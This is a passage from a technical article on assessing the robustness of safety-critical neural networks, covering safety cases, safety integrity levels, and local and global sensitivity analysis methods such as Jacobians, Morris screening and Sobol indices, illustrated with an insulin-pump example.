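# Assessing the robustness of safety-critical neural networks with sensitivity analysis and Bayesian methods

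## What a safety case asks of a neural network

A neural network is a program that derives its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. Engineers use neural networks where a process is too complex or too poorly understood to program directly, such as judging from vibration whether a bearing is faulty, or modelling an engine. Some of these uses are safety-critical, meaning a failure could kill or injure people, wreck equipment or harm the environment. Before such a system enters service, its developers usually have to argue that it is acceptably safe, and an assessor has to decide whether the argument holds. Sensitivity analysis and Bayesian methods supply evidence for that decision. Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly each input affects a network's output. Bayesian methods limit how closely a network fits its data and estimate the uncertainty in its predictions.

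### How a network gets its behaviour

In a feed-forward network, numbers travel in one direction, from inputs to outputs, with no loops. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, describes the commonest type, the multi-layer perceptron, in a thesis for a joint project of Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses and certifies ships, industrial plant and software. The input units hold the measurements. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by an adjustable number, a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. The output units then combine the hidden values with weights of their own. For a network with one output:

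hⱼ = g(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

y = c + Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ

Here the x's are the inputs, the h's are the hidden values and y is the output. The w's and v's are weights, the b's and c are adjustable constants, and g is the fixed curve, often S-shaped. A network with three inputs, four hidden units and one output has 21 adjustable numbers. Modern deep networks have many more layers and may have billions of weights, but the principle is the same. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy. Paven cautions that the proof shows a good approximation exists but gives no method for finding it.

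Training is the search for it. The developer collects pairs of inputs and correct outputs (targets) and chooses an error function, typically the sum of squared differences:

E(w) = ½ Σₙ (y(xₙ; w) − tₙ)²

An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights step by step to lower E. It may stop in a dip that is not the lowest, so Nabney, Paven and colleagues, in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, advise several runs from different random starting points. The choice of error function also affects safety, because training aims to reduce the total error over all examples. Under squared error, the ideal output for a given input is the average of the targets that occur there, and one error of 10 units adds as much to the total as errors of 0.1 on ten thousand examples.

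A network can also fit its training data too closely. Real data contain noise, partly from imprecise instruments, and a flexible network can fit the noise along with the pattern. Paven illustrates this overfitting with a simple curve. A complex model passed through every noisy training point but missed new points by wide margins. A simpler model fitted the training points less well but did far better on the new ones. With more data, the complex model became more accurate than the simple one within the region the data covered, so overfitting depends on a model's complexity relative to the amount of data. The developer wants the network to generalise, which means performing well on inputs that played no part in training. The usual check is to hold some data back. As training proceeds, error on the training data keeps falling, while error on the held-back data falls and then begins to rise.

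### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence uses almost the same definition, and its guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), accepts historical records, analyses, test results and expert judgement as evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

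Hawkins uses an insulin pump as a worked example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Each term must be defined: which pump, what counts as routine, and what "adequately safe" means (here, that the makers have reduced every risk as low as is reasonably practicable). The argument then splits the claim by hazard, into separate claims about blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. The splitting continues until evidence can directly support each remaining claim.

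Suppose that a neural network in the pump reads the patient's recent glucose levels and sets the dose. The claim about low blood sugar then depends on the claim that the network does not call for a dangerous overdose. Any test result, sensitivity score or error bar in the safety case has to support that second claim, and the case must give a reason for thinking that it does. Hawkins, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, calls this reason the warrant, and for neural networks it is usually the weak part of the argument. If the network gave an acceptable dose in 99.9% of tests, concluding that the pump will not overdose patients assumes that the test inputs resemble those of real patients and that the remaining 0.1% would do no serious harm.

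Hawkins notes that safety arguments are mostly inductive, so the evidence makes a claim more or less probable but never proves it. Having a safety case also guarantees little. After a Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and amounted to paperwork. Hawkins therefore separates the risk argument, which addresses the causes of each hazard, from the confidence argument, which explains why the evidence can be trusted. A developer can write at length about the quality of the training process without addressing the chance of an overdose.

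### The steps and the targets

What Lloyd's Register expected of a safety case in the 1990s appears in Fischer (1997), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a second thesis from the Aston project under the same title as Paven's. Fischer lists eight activities:

1. Establish the safety requirements: what the system must do, and how reliably.
2. Identify the hazards, internal and external, by a formal technique.
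3. Estimate the frequency or probability of each hazard.
4. Estimate the risk and compare it with the criteria.
5. Demonstrate that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
6. Find changes to design or procedure that would remove a hazard, make it rarer or soften its consequences.
7. Describe the installation and its protective measures in detail.
8. Describe the safety management system and check that its procedures suit the risks.

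Fischer leaves the safety requirements to those who understand the surrounding system, because these requirements depend entirely on the application. The thesis focuses on identifying the network's hazards, estimating their probability and comparing that estimate with a target.

That target is often a safety integrity level, which is a band of failure probability. Level 4 is the most demanding. Fischer took the bands from a 1995 draft of the international standard for electronic safety systems, now IEC 61508.

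| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Upper limit in words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | one failure in 10,000 demands |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | one failure in 1,000 demands |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | one failure in 100 demands |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | one failure in 10 demands |

A "demand" is an occasion on which the function has to act. The bands suit functions that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown, and a guide from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs limits them to functions with at most one demand a year. For functions that act often or continuously, the standard has a different table, in dangerous failures per hour, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. The network in the imagined pump sets doses all day, so it would fall under the hourly table.

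Even the middle levels require extensive testing. A function that fails, on average, three times in a thousand demands still has about a one in twenty chance of completing 1,000 independent tests without a failure (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean run of that length is therefore decent support for level 2 but negligible support for level 3.

### Why assurance for ordinary software does not carry over

Assessors come to trust conventional software partly by testing it and partly by reading it. Nabney and colleagues use a model of a marine engine to show how a neural network differs. A conventional team works out the equations that describe the engine's physics and programs them, in principle without ever touching an engine. A team using a neural network takes measurements from a real engine and trains the network to reproduce the relationships in them. An assessor can ask what any line of the conventional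 program is for and check it against the equations. In the trained network, everything specific to the engine is in the weights, and no one can tell whether a weight of 0.37 is correct by looking at it.

There is also no complete specification to check the weights against. A developer who could state the right output for every input could program it directly and would not need a network. The developer has only a goal and a finite set of examples, so the data serve as part of the specification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the notion of a specification must now cover the data and the learning process, and that most earlier standards do not fit as a result. The aviation software standard DO-178C, for example, calls for tests of all the conditions that contribute to a decision in the code. But the code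 of a simple feed-forward network consists of multiplications, additions and a fixed curve, with almost no decisions, and a single test input runs nearly all of it. The developer could therefore reach full coverage quickly and learn almost nothing about the risk of overdoses.

Assessors can certify the general-purpose software that trains and runs a network in the usual way, because it is small and entirely algorithmic. Nabney and colleagues compare this software to a compiler, and the trained weights to the machine code that a compiler produces. Certifying the software establishes that the computer evaluates the network correctly, but not that the network's answer is safe. A network can run exactly as trained, with no fault in any program, and still produce a hazardous output.

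Nabney and colleagues conclude that assessment of the weights is necessarily statistical. They see this as a possible advantage, since safety cases typically limit the probability of failure anyway. They also argue that conventional engineering is less exact than the contrast with networks implies. An engineer who designs a controller from a linear model of a non-linear plant also relies on an approximation fitted to data, and allows for the error with a generous margin. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty only from networks, but the engineer generally knows what the linear model leaves out, while the developer of a network often does not know what the network leaves out.

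### Average case, worst case, unfamiliar inputs

When assessment is statistical, "Is the network reliable?" becomes at least three questions, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

The average-case question is how often the network will be wrong in service. This depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use, because errors on common inputs count for more than errors on rare ones. Tests on inputs drawn from that profile give an estimate of the error rate. Theory can sometimes guarantee a limit on it, and Paven describes such a guarantee for networks that sort inputs into two classes. For a tolerable error rate ε below one in four, the theory gives a number of training examples, K, that depends on ε and the network's architecture. If the network correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of K randomly drawn examples,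 and all future inputs come from the same distribution, then with probability close to 1 its future error rate is at most ε. Paven warns that K is usually very large, because the theory allows for the unluckiest possible sample and assumes nothing about the smoothness of the function. The guarantee limits how often errors occur, but not which inputs cause them or how bad they are.

The worst-case question concerns exactly those inputs: what is the most harmful output that the network could produce under a permitted disturbance, such as any change to the glucose reading within the sensor's tolerance? That output can be dangerous even when average performance is excellent. Suppose that the pump's network overdoses only within a narrow range of input values that the operational profile reaches once in a million doses. Random testing will almost certainly miss that range, even though it may lie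 very close to readings that occur every day. How much this matters depends on where the disturbances come from. Ordinary sensor noise will rarely push the input into the range, but an attacker who can alter the readings will search for it, and a sensor stuck at the wrong value could keep the input there for hours.

Both questions assume that someone has listed the relevant inputs. The remaining question is what happens when the system meets inputs unlike its training data, known as distribution shift. For example, a patient may be taking a drug that no one in the data was taking. The network will still produce a dose, but the dose alone doesn't show that it is a guess. Paven stresses that networks can be accurate where training data are dense and are usually poor where data are sparse. A point midway between two distant training examples can be less safe to predict than a point just beyond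 one of them, so "outside the data" is hard to define. Test data held back from the original source cannot expose the problem, and neither can a worst-case search limited to small disturbances of known inputs. Nabney and colleagues recommend that safety-critical applications monitor the novelty of each input, so that the rest of the system can discount the output when necessary. Researchers have tended to study these problems separately. Tambon and colleagues, who reviewed 217 papers, treat robustness (whether outputs stay acceptable under disturbance) and uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs as separate fields, and found few links between the main areas of certification research.

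Sensitivity analysis mainly addresses the average case. It describes how the output responds to ordinary variation in each input, around one operating point or across a whole distribution, but it does not search for the most damaging combination of changes. Bayesian training also began with the average case, because it aimed to reduce overfitting, which concerns typical error on new data from the same source. Its error bars, ranges meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, also give some information about unfamiliar inputs, since Nabney and colleagues link the bars' width to the density of the training data nearby. Neither family of methods was originally designed for the worst case, though researchers have since tried to use both for it.

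## Measuring the effect of each input near one operating point

An operating point is a particular set of input values, such as an engine's speed, load and temperature at cruise. Local sensitivity analysis measures how much a network's output changes when one input changes slightly from its value at that point. This measure is a derivative, which anyone with the network's weights can calculate exactly because every step in the network is a known formula. Engineers have used such derivatives on plant data for decades. *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Engelbrecht, 1999) mentions a study by Guo and Uhrig that used them to find which measurements were most strongly related to lost electricity production at a nuclear power station.

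### From weights to derivatives

Take the network with one hidden layer and one output from the previous section, and write zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ for the total that reaches hidden unit j, so that hⱼ = g(zⱼ). Now raise input xᵢ by a tiny amount δ. The total zⱼ rises by wⱼᵢδ. The hidden value hⱼ changes by that amount times g′(zⱼ), the slope of the curve at zⱼ, and the output weight vⱼ then multiplies the change once more. The input reaches the output through every hidden unit, so the effects add up:

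∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ g′(zⱼ) wⱼᵢ

This is the chain rule of calculus. A network with several outputs has a derivative for each pair of output and input, and these form a table called the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input:

J = V D W

W contains the weights into the hidden layer, and V contains the weights out of it. D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes g′(zⱼ). Each further hidden layer adds another weight matrix and another slope matrix to the product.

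Only D depends on the operating point. If g is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the slope is h(1 − h), which peaks at ¼ when z = 0. If g is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), the slope is 1 − h², which peaks at 1 when z = 0. Both slopes fall towards zero as z moves away from zero. A hidden unit on the flat part of its curve is saturated, so a small change in its inputs barely changes its output.

The alternative is to nudge the input by a small δ, run the network again and divide the change in output by δ. Engelbrecht points out that this approximates the derivative only when δ is close to zero. It is still a useful check on the exact calculation, which is easy to get wrong. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes a software package that calculates these derivatives, but it lists the slope of tanh as 1 − tanh(z) instead of 1 − tanh²(z). The two formulas agree at z = 0, but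 at z = −1 the misprint gives 1.76 instead of 0.42. An assessor who copied it into a program would find the mistake by nudging the inputs at a few points away from zero.

### Whether the derivatives match the real process

An exact derivative of the network may still be a poor estimate of the derivative of the process that the network models. Engelbrecht cites proofs that as a network converges to the true function, its derivatives converge to the true derivatives, but these proofs concern the limit, which a real network does not reach. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(100x) changes the output by at most 0.01 but changes the derivative by as much as 1.

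Engelbrecht tested how well a network's derivatives match the true ones, using functions with known derivatives. For the first function, sin(2π(1 − z²)) with z between −1 and 1, he trained the network fifty times on the same 240 points, with different starting weights each time. On 60 test points, the correlation between the network's output and the true function averaged 0.992, and the correlation for the derivative averaged 0.941. These correlations leave under 2% of the variation unexplained for the function and about 11% for its derivative. A second, noisier function gave 0.998 and 0.929. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since a derivative that was half the correct size everywhere would still score 1. Engelbrecht judged the match good enough for the uses in the thesis, which included removing superfluous inputs and choosing training examples.

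If the network's derivative differs from that of the process, the error counts against a claim that the network has learned the right physics. For a claim that the network will not magnify sensor noise, the network's own derivative is the right quantity even if it matches the process badly, because the network is what will be running.

### Summarising many operating points

A Jacobian describes one point, and a data set may contain thousands. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz summarise the derivatives for each input over all N data points. Writing sₙ for the derivative at point n, they use the mean, the standard deviation (how widely the derivatives are spread around the mean) and the root mean square:

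mean = (1/N) Σₙ sₙ

root mean square = √((1/N) Σₙ sₙ²)

The mean keeps the sign of each derivative, so positive and negative values can cancel. The package's demonstration shows this on data that followed Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus a little noise, so the true importance of each input is known. A third input, X₃, had no effect on Y. The inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true derivative for X₁ is 2X₁, which is positive for half the data and negative for the other half.

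| Input | True derivative | Mean over the data | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2X₁ | about 0 | about 2 |
| X₂ | −0.5 | about −0.5 | about 0 |
| X₃ | 0 | −0.003 | 0.030 |

X₁ has the largest effect of the three inputs, but its mean makes it look as irrelevant as X₃. The root mean square, which is about 2 for X₁ and 0.03 for X₃, ranks them correctly. The standard deviation also shows that X₂ acts almost linearly and X₁ does not. There is no agreed threshold for treating a standard deviation as near zero, and Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz call setting one non-trivial.

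The individual derivatives were less accurate than the summaries. The network's derivative for X₂ was −0.45 at the first data point and −0.35 at the second, but the correct value is −0.5 everywhere. An error of 29% at one point does not prevent the inputs from being ranked, but it would matter to someone who relied on the derivative at that point.

The root mean square has a weakness of its own, because an input that matters only in a small region can disappear into the average. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, therefore calculate a whole family of averages:

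M(α) = ((1/N) Σₙ |sₙ|^α)^(1/α)

With α = 1, M is the mean absolute value of the derivative, and with α = 2 it is the root mean square. As α grows, the largest derivatives dominate, and in the limit M is the maximum absolute value over the data. If M rises steeply with α, the input has a much stronger effect in some part of the data than the mean or root mean square would suggest.

Their test used 50,000 points and eight inputs, five of them irrelevant, with Y = X₁² + 2X₂ + 0.1·∛X₃. They calculated the derivatives directly from this formula instead of training a network, so that modelling error could not affect the comparison. The root mean square ranked X₃ far below X₁ and X₂, as did two popular alternatives, permutation and SHAP. Permutation shuffles one input's values and measures how much accuracy drops, while SHAP averages an input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs.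 Above α = 4, however, the value for X₃ rose rapidly because the cube root is extremely steep near zero.

Changes in X₃ near zero cause only small changes in Y, although the authors conclude that the effect is large. The derivative for X₃ exceeds that for X₂ only when X₃ is within about 0.002 of zero, and crossing that interval changes Y by about 0.025. Even changing X₃ from −3 to 3 changes Y by less than 0.3, while the same change in X₂ changes it by 12. A large maximum derivative is a good reason to examine a region more closely, but the effect on the output also depends on how far the steep part extends.

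On real data the methods can disagree, and the true importance of each input isn't known, so there is no way to check which method is right. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues trained a network on house prices from the 1990 California census. The derivatives ranked longitude and latitude as the most important inputs. SHAP, which took too much computation to run on more than 1,000 of the data points, ranked them near the bottom. Permutation gave them negative importance, meaning that shuffling the locations made the network more accurate. The researchers favoured the derivatives because a map shows that prices depend heavily on location. But a sensitivity score describes the network, which may have made poor use of location even though prices depend on it.

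All these figures also depend on units. If a pressure goes into the network in bars instead of pascals, its derivative grows by a factor of 100,000. The usual remedy is to rescale every input to a similar spread before training. For a safety case, multiplying each derivative by the sensor's tolerance is often more useful, because it gives the change in output that the sensor's permitted error could cause.

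### Scores from the weights alone

Two older scores need no data and no slopes. Garson's method multiplies the weights along each route from an input to the output, ignores their signs, adds up the products and expresses the total as a share of the totals for all inputs. Olden's method keeps the signs and omits the rescaling:

Garson: Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ wⱼᵢ| / Σₖ Σⱼ |vⱼ wⱼₖ|

Olden: Oᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ wⱼᵢ

Olden's score is the derivative formula above without the slopes g′(zⱼ). In a tanh network, it therefore equals the derivative at a point where every hidden unit is at the centre of its curve, where the slope is 1. The operating data may not include such a point, and for some values of the constants bⱼ no such point exists.

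A network with one input and two hidden units shows how far the score can mislead:

y = tanh(x − 1) − tanh(x + 1)

The products of the weights are 1 and −1, so Olden's score is 0. Yet x is the only input, and the output changes from −1.52 at x = 0 to −0.04 at x = 3. Garson's method can make the opposite error by counting routes that have no net effect. If two hidden units are identical except that their output weights are 1 and −1, their contributions cancel at every point, so the inputs have no effect through them, but Garson's method counts both routes in full. Both scores are quick to calculate, and Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz concede that derivatives take longer. But the scores are the same at every operating point, so they cannot support a claim about any particular one.

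### Passing sensor noise through the network

The Jacobian also converts uncertainty about the inputs into uncertainty about the output. Let δ be the list of errors in the sensor readings, with mean zero, and let Σ be their covariance, a table with each sensor's variance on the diagonal and, elsewhere, figures for how far the errors of each pair of sensors move together. For small errors the output changes by about Jδ. Averaging the products of these changes gives

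output covariance ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. With a single output and independent sensor errors of standard deviation σᵢ, this reduces to

σ_y² ≈ Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² σᵢ²

Fischer reached the same result one layer at a time, under the name "perturbation model". For hidden units m and n, the covariance of their errors is g′(zₘ) g′(zₙ) wₘ Σ wₙᵀ, where wₘ is the row of weights into unit m. Fischer's example has three inputs and five hidden units, so the first layer produces a five-by-five table of covariances. The off-diagonal entries are essential because all five units receive the same noisy readings, so their errors are related, and treating them as independent would give the wrong total. Each later layer takes the previous layer's table as its input covariance, up to the output. Fischer also includes a term for errors in the trained weights, which a Bayesian calculation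 supplies, and drops the term that links weight errors to sensor errors, treating the two as independent.

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and the output y = tanh(2a + 0.5b). At (0, 0) tanh has a slope of 1, so the gradient (the Jacobian of a single output) is (2, 0.5). Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a and 0.2 on b. Then

σ_y² ≈ 2² × 0.1² + 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05

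and the output noise is about 0.22. Input a contributes four-fifths of the variance although its sensor is twice as precise. The exact figure, allowing for the curve, is about 0.21.

The calculation assumes that the two sensors err independently. If a shared power supply makes their errors perfectly correlated, the contributions add directly and the output noise is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An assessor should therefore ask where the off-diagonal entries of Σ came from, particularly if they are all zero.

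Fischer argues that the method is sound for S-shaped curves because their slope has an upper limit. That limit bounds how much a unit can magnify noise, but it doesn't control how much the slope changes over the width of the disturbance, which determines the accuracy of the approximation. Fischer also leaves for later work the claim that input noise does little harm where the function is flat and a lot where it is steep. This follows directly from J Σ Jᵀ for small noise, but fails for disturbances large enough to leave the flat region.

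### Changing one input by a finite amount

To study a larger disturbance directly, the assessor adds a change Δ to one input, leaves the others alone and records y(x + Δ) − y(x). This method involves no approximation and works on any network the assessor can run, even without access to the weights. The result applies only to that Δ and that starting point, so the assessor needs to justify both choices.

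One of several variants adds random noise to an input and records the change in the network's error rather than in its output. Another, Lek's profile method, varies one input across its range while holding the others at fixed values, such as their medians. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz warn that this can create combinations of inputs absent from the training data, such as an engine at full load and idling speed. This matters less in a fault study, because a failed sensor produces that sort of combination.

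Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, applied finite changes to VGG-16, an image-recognition network built from five blocks of layers. They chose this method because variance-based indices, which measure an input's effect over its whole range, were practical only for their small medical network. Their images were 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 inputs to change one at a time. For each input, they recorded how much the overall size of a block's output changed. The three colours gave clearly different sensitivity maps in the first block but similar ones by the fourth, and sensitivity shrank with depth. Miao and Matveev admit that they could draw few firm conclusions from the maps. Part of the difficulty is their formula, which subtracts the size of the old output from the size of the new one. If a block's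 output changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the score would be zero because both outputs have size 1.

Changing one input at a time also misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together. If y = ab, the gradient at (0, 0) is zero and changing either input alone leaves y at 0, but changing both to 1 raises y to 1.

### Saturated units and large faults

In the earlier example, y = tanh(2a + 0.5b), moving the operating point from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0) raises 2a + 0.5b to 3. The output is then 0.995, and the slope of tanh drops to 0.0099. The gradient is about (0.020, 0.005), a hundredth of its former size, so the same sensor noise now produces output noise of about 0.002. By this measure, the network looks far safer at (1.5, 0) than at (0, 0).

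Now suppose that the sensor for a loses its connection and reads 0. The output falls from 0.995 to 0, which is some 450 times the standard deviation that the noise calculation gave. Smaller errors in a show where the linear estimate fails:

| Fall in a from 1.5 | Change in output predicted by the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.233 |
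| 1.5 | 0.030 | 0.995 |

The gradient is adequate for a fall of 0.1, the size of ordinary noise. For the full fault it is wrong by a factor of more than 30, because the fault moves the unit off the flat part of its curve and down the steep part, and the slope at the starting point gives no information about the steep part. The weights have not changed, so Garson's method still gives a 80% of the importance and b 20%, as it did at (0, 0). Here that is a better guide to the fault than the gradient, but only because a network with one hidden unit has no routes whose effects can cancel.

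Saturation can therefore make a network look more robust than it is. Engelbrecht recounts that Fu and Chen, who studied how to make networks less sensitive to their inputs, recommended saturating logistic hidden units by keeping their outputs close to 0 or 1. This reduces the response to small noise but gives no protection against a failed sensor, and an assessor who sees the low score may conclude that none is needed. A developer who reports small derivatives should also report how many hidden units were saturated at each operating point, which the values g′(zⱼ) already show.

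A low score can also be a hazard. A network that ignored glucose altogether would have a sensitivity to glucose of exactly zero. Or suppose the glucose sensor in the insulin pump sticks at a high reading while the patient's blood sugar falls. The network's input does not change, so neither does its output, and the pump continues to give a large dose. Sensitivity analysis would not reveal the error, because it measures how much the output changes, not whether it is correct.

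Evidence about large faults has to come from simulating them. The hazard analysis should already list how each sensor can fail, for instance by reading zero, reading full scale or freezing at its last value. The developer can impose each failure on recorded operating data and compare the network's output with what the situation required. Five sensors, three kinds of failure and 10,000 recorded points require 150,000 runs, which a small network completes in seconds. Covering every pair of simultaneous sensor failures takes another 900,000 runs.

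## Measuring the effect of each input over its whole range

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their full ranges and measures how much each one contributes to the variation in the output. The analyst gives every input a probability distribution, ideally the one it will have in service, and runs the network on samples from those distributions. By contrast, a derivative describes only one operating point, and a fault study covers only the faults that someone listed.

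Suppose that a network has learned this function exactly:

f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

The three inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. At the origin the gradient is (1, 0, 0), because the product x₂x₃, like ab in the previous section, has zero slope there. An assessor who relied on the gradient would keep x₁ and discard x₂ and x₃. With x₂ and x₃ fixed at zero, f stays between −1 and 1, but when all three inputs vary over their full ranges, f ranges from −3 to 3.

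### Screening inputs with few runs

The cheapest global method is the one Morris proposed in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). The analyst divides each input's range into a few levels, picks a random point on the resulting grid and moves one input at a time, in random order, by a fixed step Δ. Each move gives an elementary effect:

dᵢ = (f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x)) / Δ

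A path that moves each of the k inputs once takes k + 1 runs and yields one elementary effect per input. Repeating it from r random starting points takes r(k + 1) runs. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) gives 10 to 50 as the usual range for r, so a network with 20 inputs needs between 210 and 1,050 runs.

Morris summarised the effects of each input by their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. In the example, the effect of x₁ is always 1. The effect of x₂ is 2x₃, whose positive and negative values cancel in the mean, as signed derivatives do. Campolongo and colleagues therefore added μ*, the mean of the absolute values of the effects. With four levels per input (−1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1), μ* is 1 for x₁ and 4/3 for x₂ and x₃. The standard deviation is 0 for x₁ and about 1.5 for the other two. A large σ means an input's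 effect depends on the starting point, but σ does not distinguish a curve in the input's own effect from an interaction with another input.

Ten random paths can miss much of the input space. Campolongo and colleagues generate 500 to 1,000 candidate paths and run the network only on the ten or so that lie furthest apart, which improves coverage without adding runs.

### Dividing up the variance

The mathematician Ilya Sobol took a more exact approach, which splits the function into parts:

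f = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d)

Here f₀ is the average output. Each fᵢ describes how the average output moves with xᵢ when all the other inputs vary freely, and fᵢⱼ is whatever the pair adds beyond its two separate effects. When the inputs are independent, the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Two ratios then summarise the role of each input. The first-order index is the share of the variance that xᵢ explains acting alone, and the total-effect index is the share in which it takes part, alone or through interactions:

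Sᵢ = Var(E(f | xᵢ)) / Var(f)

S_Tᵢ = E(Var(f | x₋ᵢ)) / Var(f)

E(f | xᵢ) is the average output at a given value of xᵢ, and x₋ᵢ is all the inputs except xᵢ. Sᵢ is the fraction of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of xᵢ. The total-effect index, S_Tᵢ, is the fraction that would remain, on average, if someone learned the values of all the other inputs. If S_Tᵢ is near zero, xᵢ can vary over its whole range with little effect on the output, so this is the index to check before discarding an input.

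In the example, each input is uniform between −1 and 1, so its variance is 1/3. The term x₁ contributes 3/9 to the output variance and the term 2x₂x₃ contributes 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, for a total of 7/9. For any fixed x₂, the average of 2x₂x₃ is zero because x₃ averages zero, so x₂ alone explains none of the variance. The same is true of x₃.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the origin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
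| Morris mean, μ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Morris mean absolute value, μ* | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| First-order index | 3/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total-effect index | 3/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |

An assessor who used only the gradient or the first-order indices would discard x₂ and x₃, even though their interaction produces most of the variance. The assessor could still detect that interactions matter, because the first-order indices add up to only 3/7 and interactions must account for the rest. The total-effect indices add up to 11/7 because they count the interaction between x₂ and x₃ once for each input.

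The indices also depend on the input ranges. If x₃ runs from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, the average of 2x₂x₃ at a given x₂ becomes 2x₂, and the first-order index of x₂ rises from 0 to 12/19, or 63%, even though the network is the same. A reader can therefore learn very little from indices reported without the input distributions. If those distributions differ from the operational profile, the indices apply to a different use of the network.

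### Estimating the indices

For most networks nobody can work out these averages by hand, so analysts estimate them by sampling. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, use a scheme due to Jansen:

1. Draw two independent tables of samples, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input.
2. For each input i, make a table C⁽ⁱ⁾ by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B.
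3. Run the network on every row of every table, and let V be the variance of the outputs from A.
4. Calculate the indices:

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − Σⱼ (f(Bⱼ) − f(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / (2NV)

S_Tᵢ ≈ Σⱼ (f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / (2NV)

Matching rows of A and C⁽ⁱ⁾ differ only in input i, so any difference between their outputs is due to that input, with the others held at that row's values. Matching rows of B and C⁽ⁱ⁾ share only input i, so if their outputs are nearly equal, input i must determine most of the output by itself.

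With d inputs there are d + 2 tables, so the method requires N(d + 2) runs. For example, three inputs with N = 1,000 require 5,000 runs. The method doesn't need access to the weights. Analysts often replace random samples with quasi-random ones, which cover the input space more evenly and so give stable estimates with fewer runs.

Miao and Matveev applied the method to a network with eight inputs and ten hidden units that predicts diabetes from clinical measurements. The confidence intervals narrowed as they raised the sample size from 128 to 65,536, which requires 655,360 runs according to the formula. The method ranked glucose, body mass index and age as the main inputs. Miao and Matveev then retrained the network on those three plus insulin, and it classified about 80% of the 200 test patients correctly, compared with 82.5% for the network with all eight inputs. When trained on the other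 four inputs, it reached about 69%. The drop from 82.5% to 80% is a difference of five patients, which could easily be chance, so the test supports the ranking. It does not show that the discarded inputs are safe to ignore, because an input could determine the prediction for a few patients while barely changing the overall accuracy.

Morris's method would need only 90 runs for the same network with ten paths, but μ* does not measure an input's share of the output variance. Campolongo and colleagues tested the method on a nine-input function with known indices, moving the inputs in three groups, which reduced the number of runs from 100 to 40. When one group held all the strong inputs, μ* was 7.9 for that group and 1.1 for the next, while the exact total-effect indices were 0.995 and 0.010. The order was right, but the first group's μ* was only about 7 times the second's, while its total-effect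 index was about 100 times as large. When every group mixed strong and weak inputs, μ* put two nearly equal groups in the wrong order. Morris's method is a good way to reduce 200 inputs to 20 before estimating Sobol's indices for those that remain.

### When the inputs are correlated

The eight measurements in the diabetes study are not independent. For instance, age and number of pregnancies rise together because older women have had more time to have children. Sobol's indices assume independent inputs, so correlation undermines both the calculation of the indices and the sampling.

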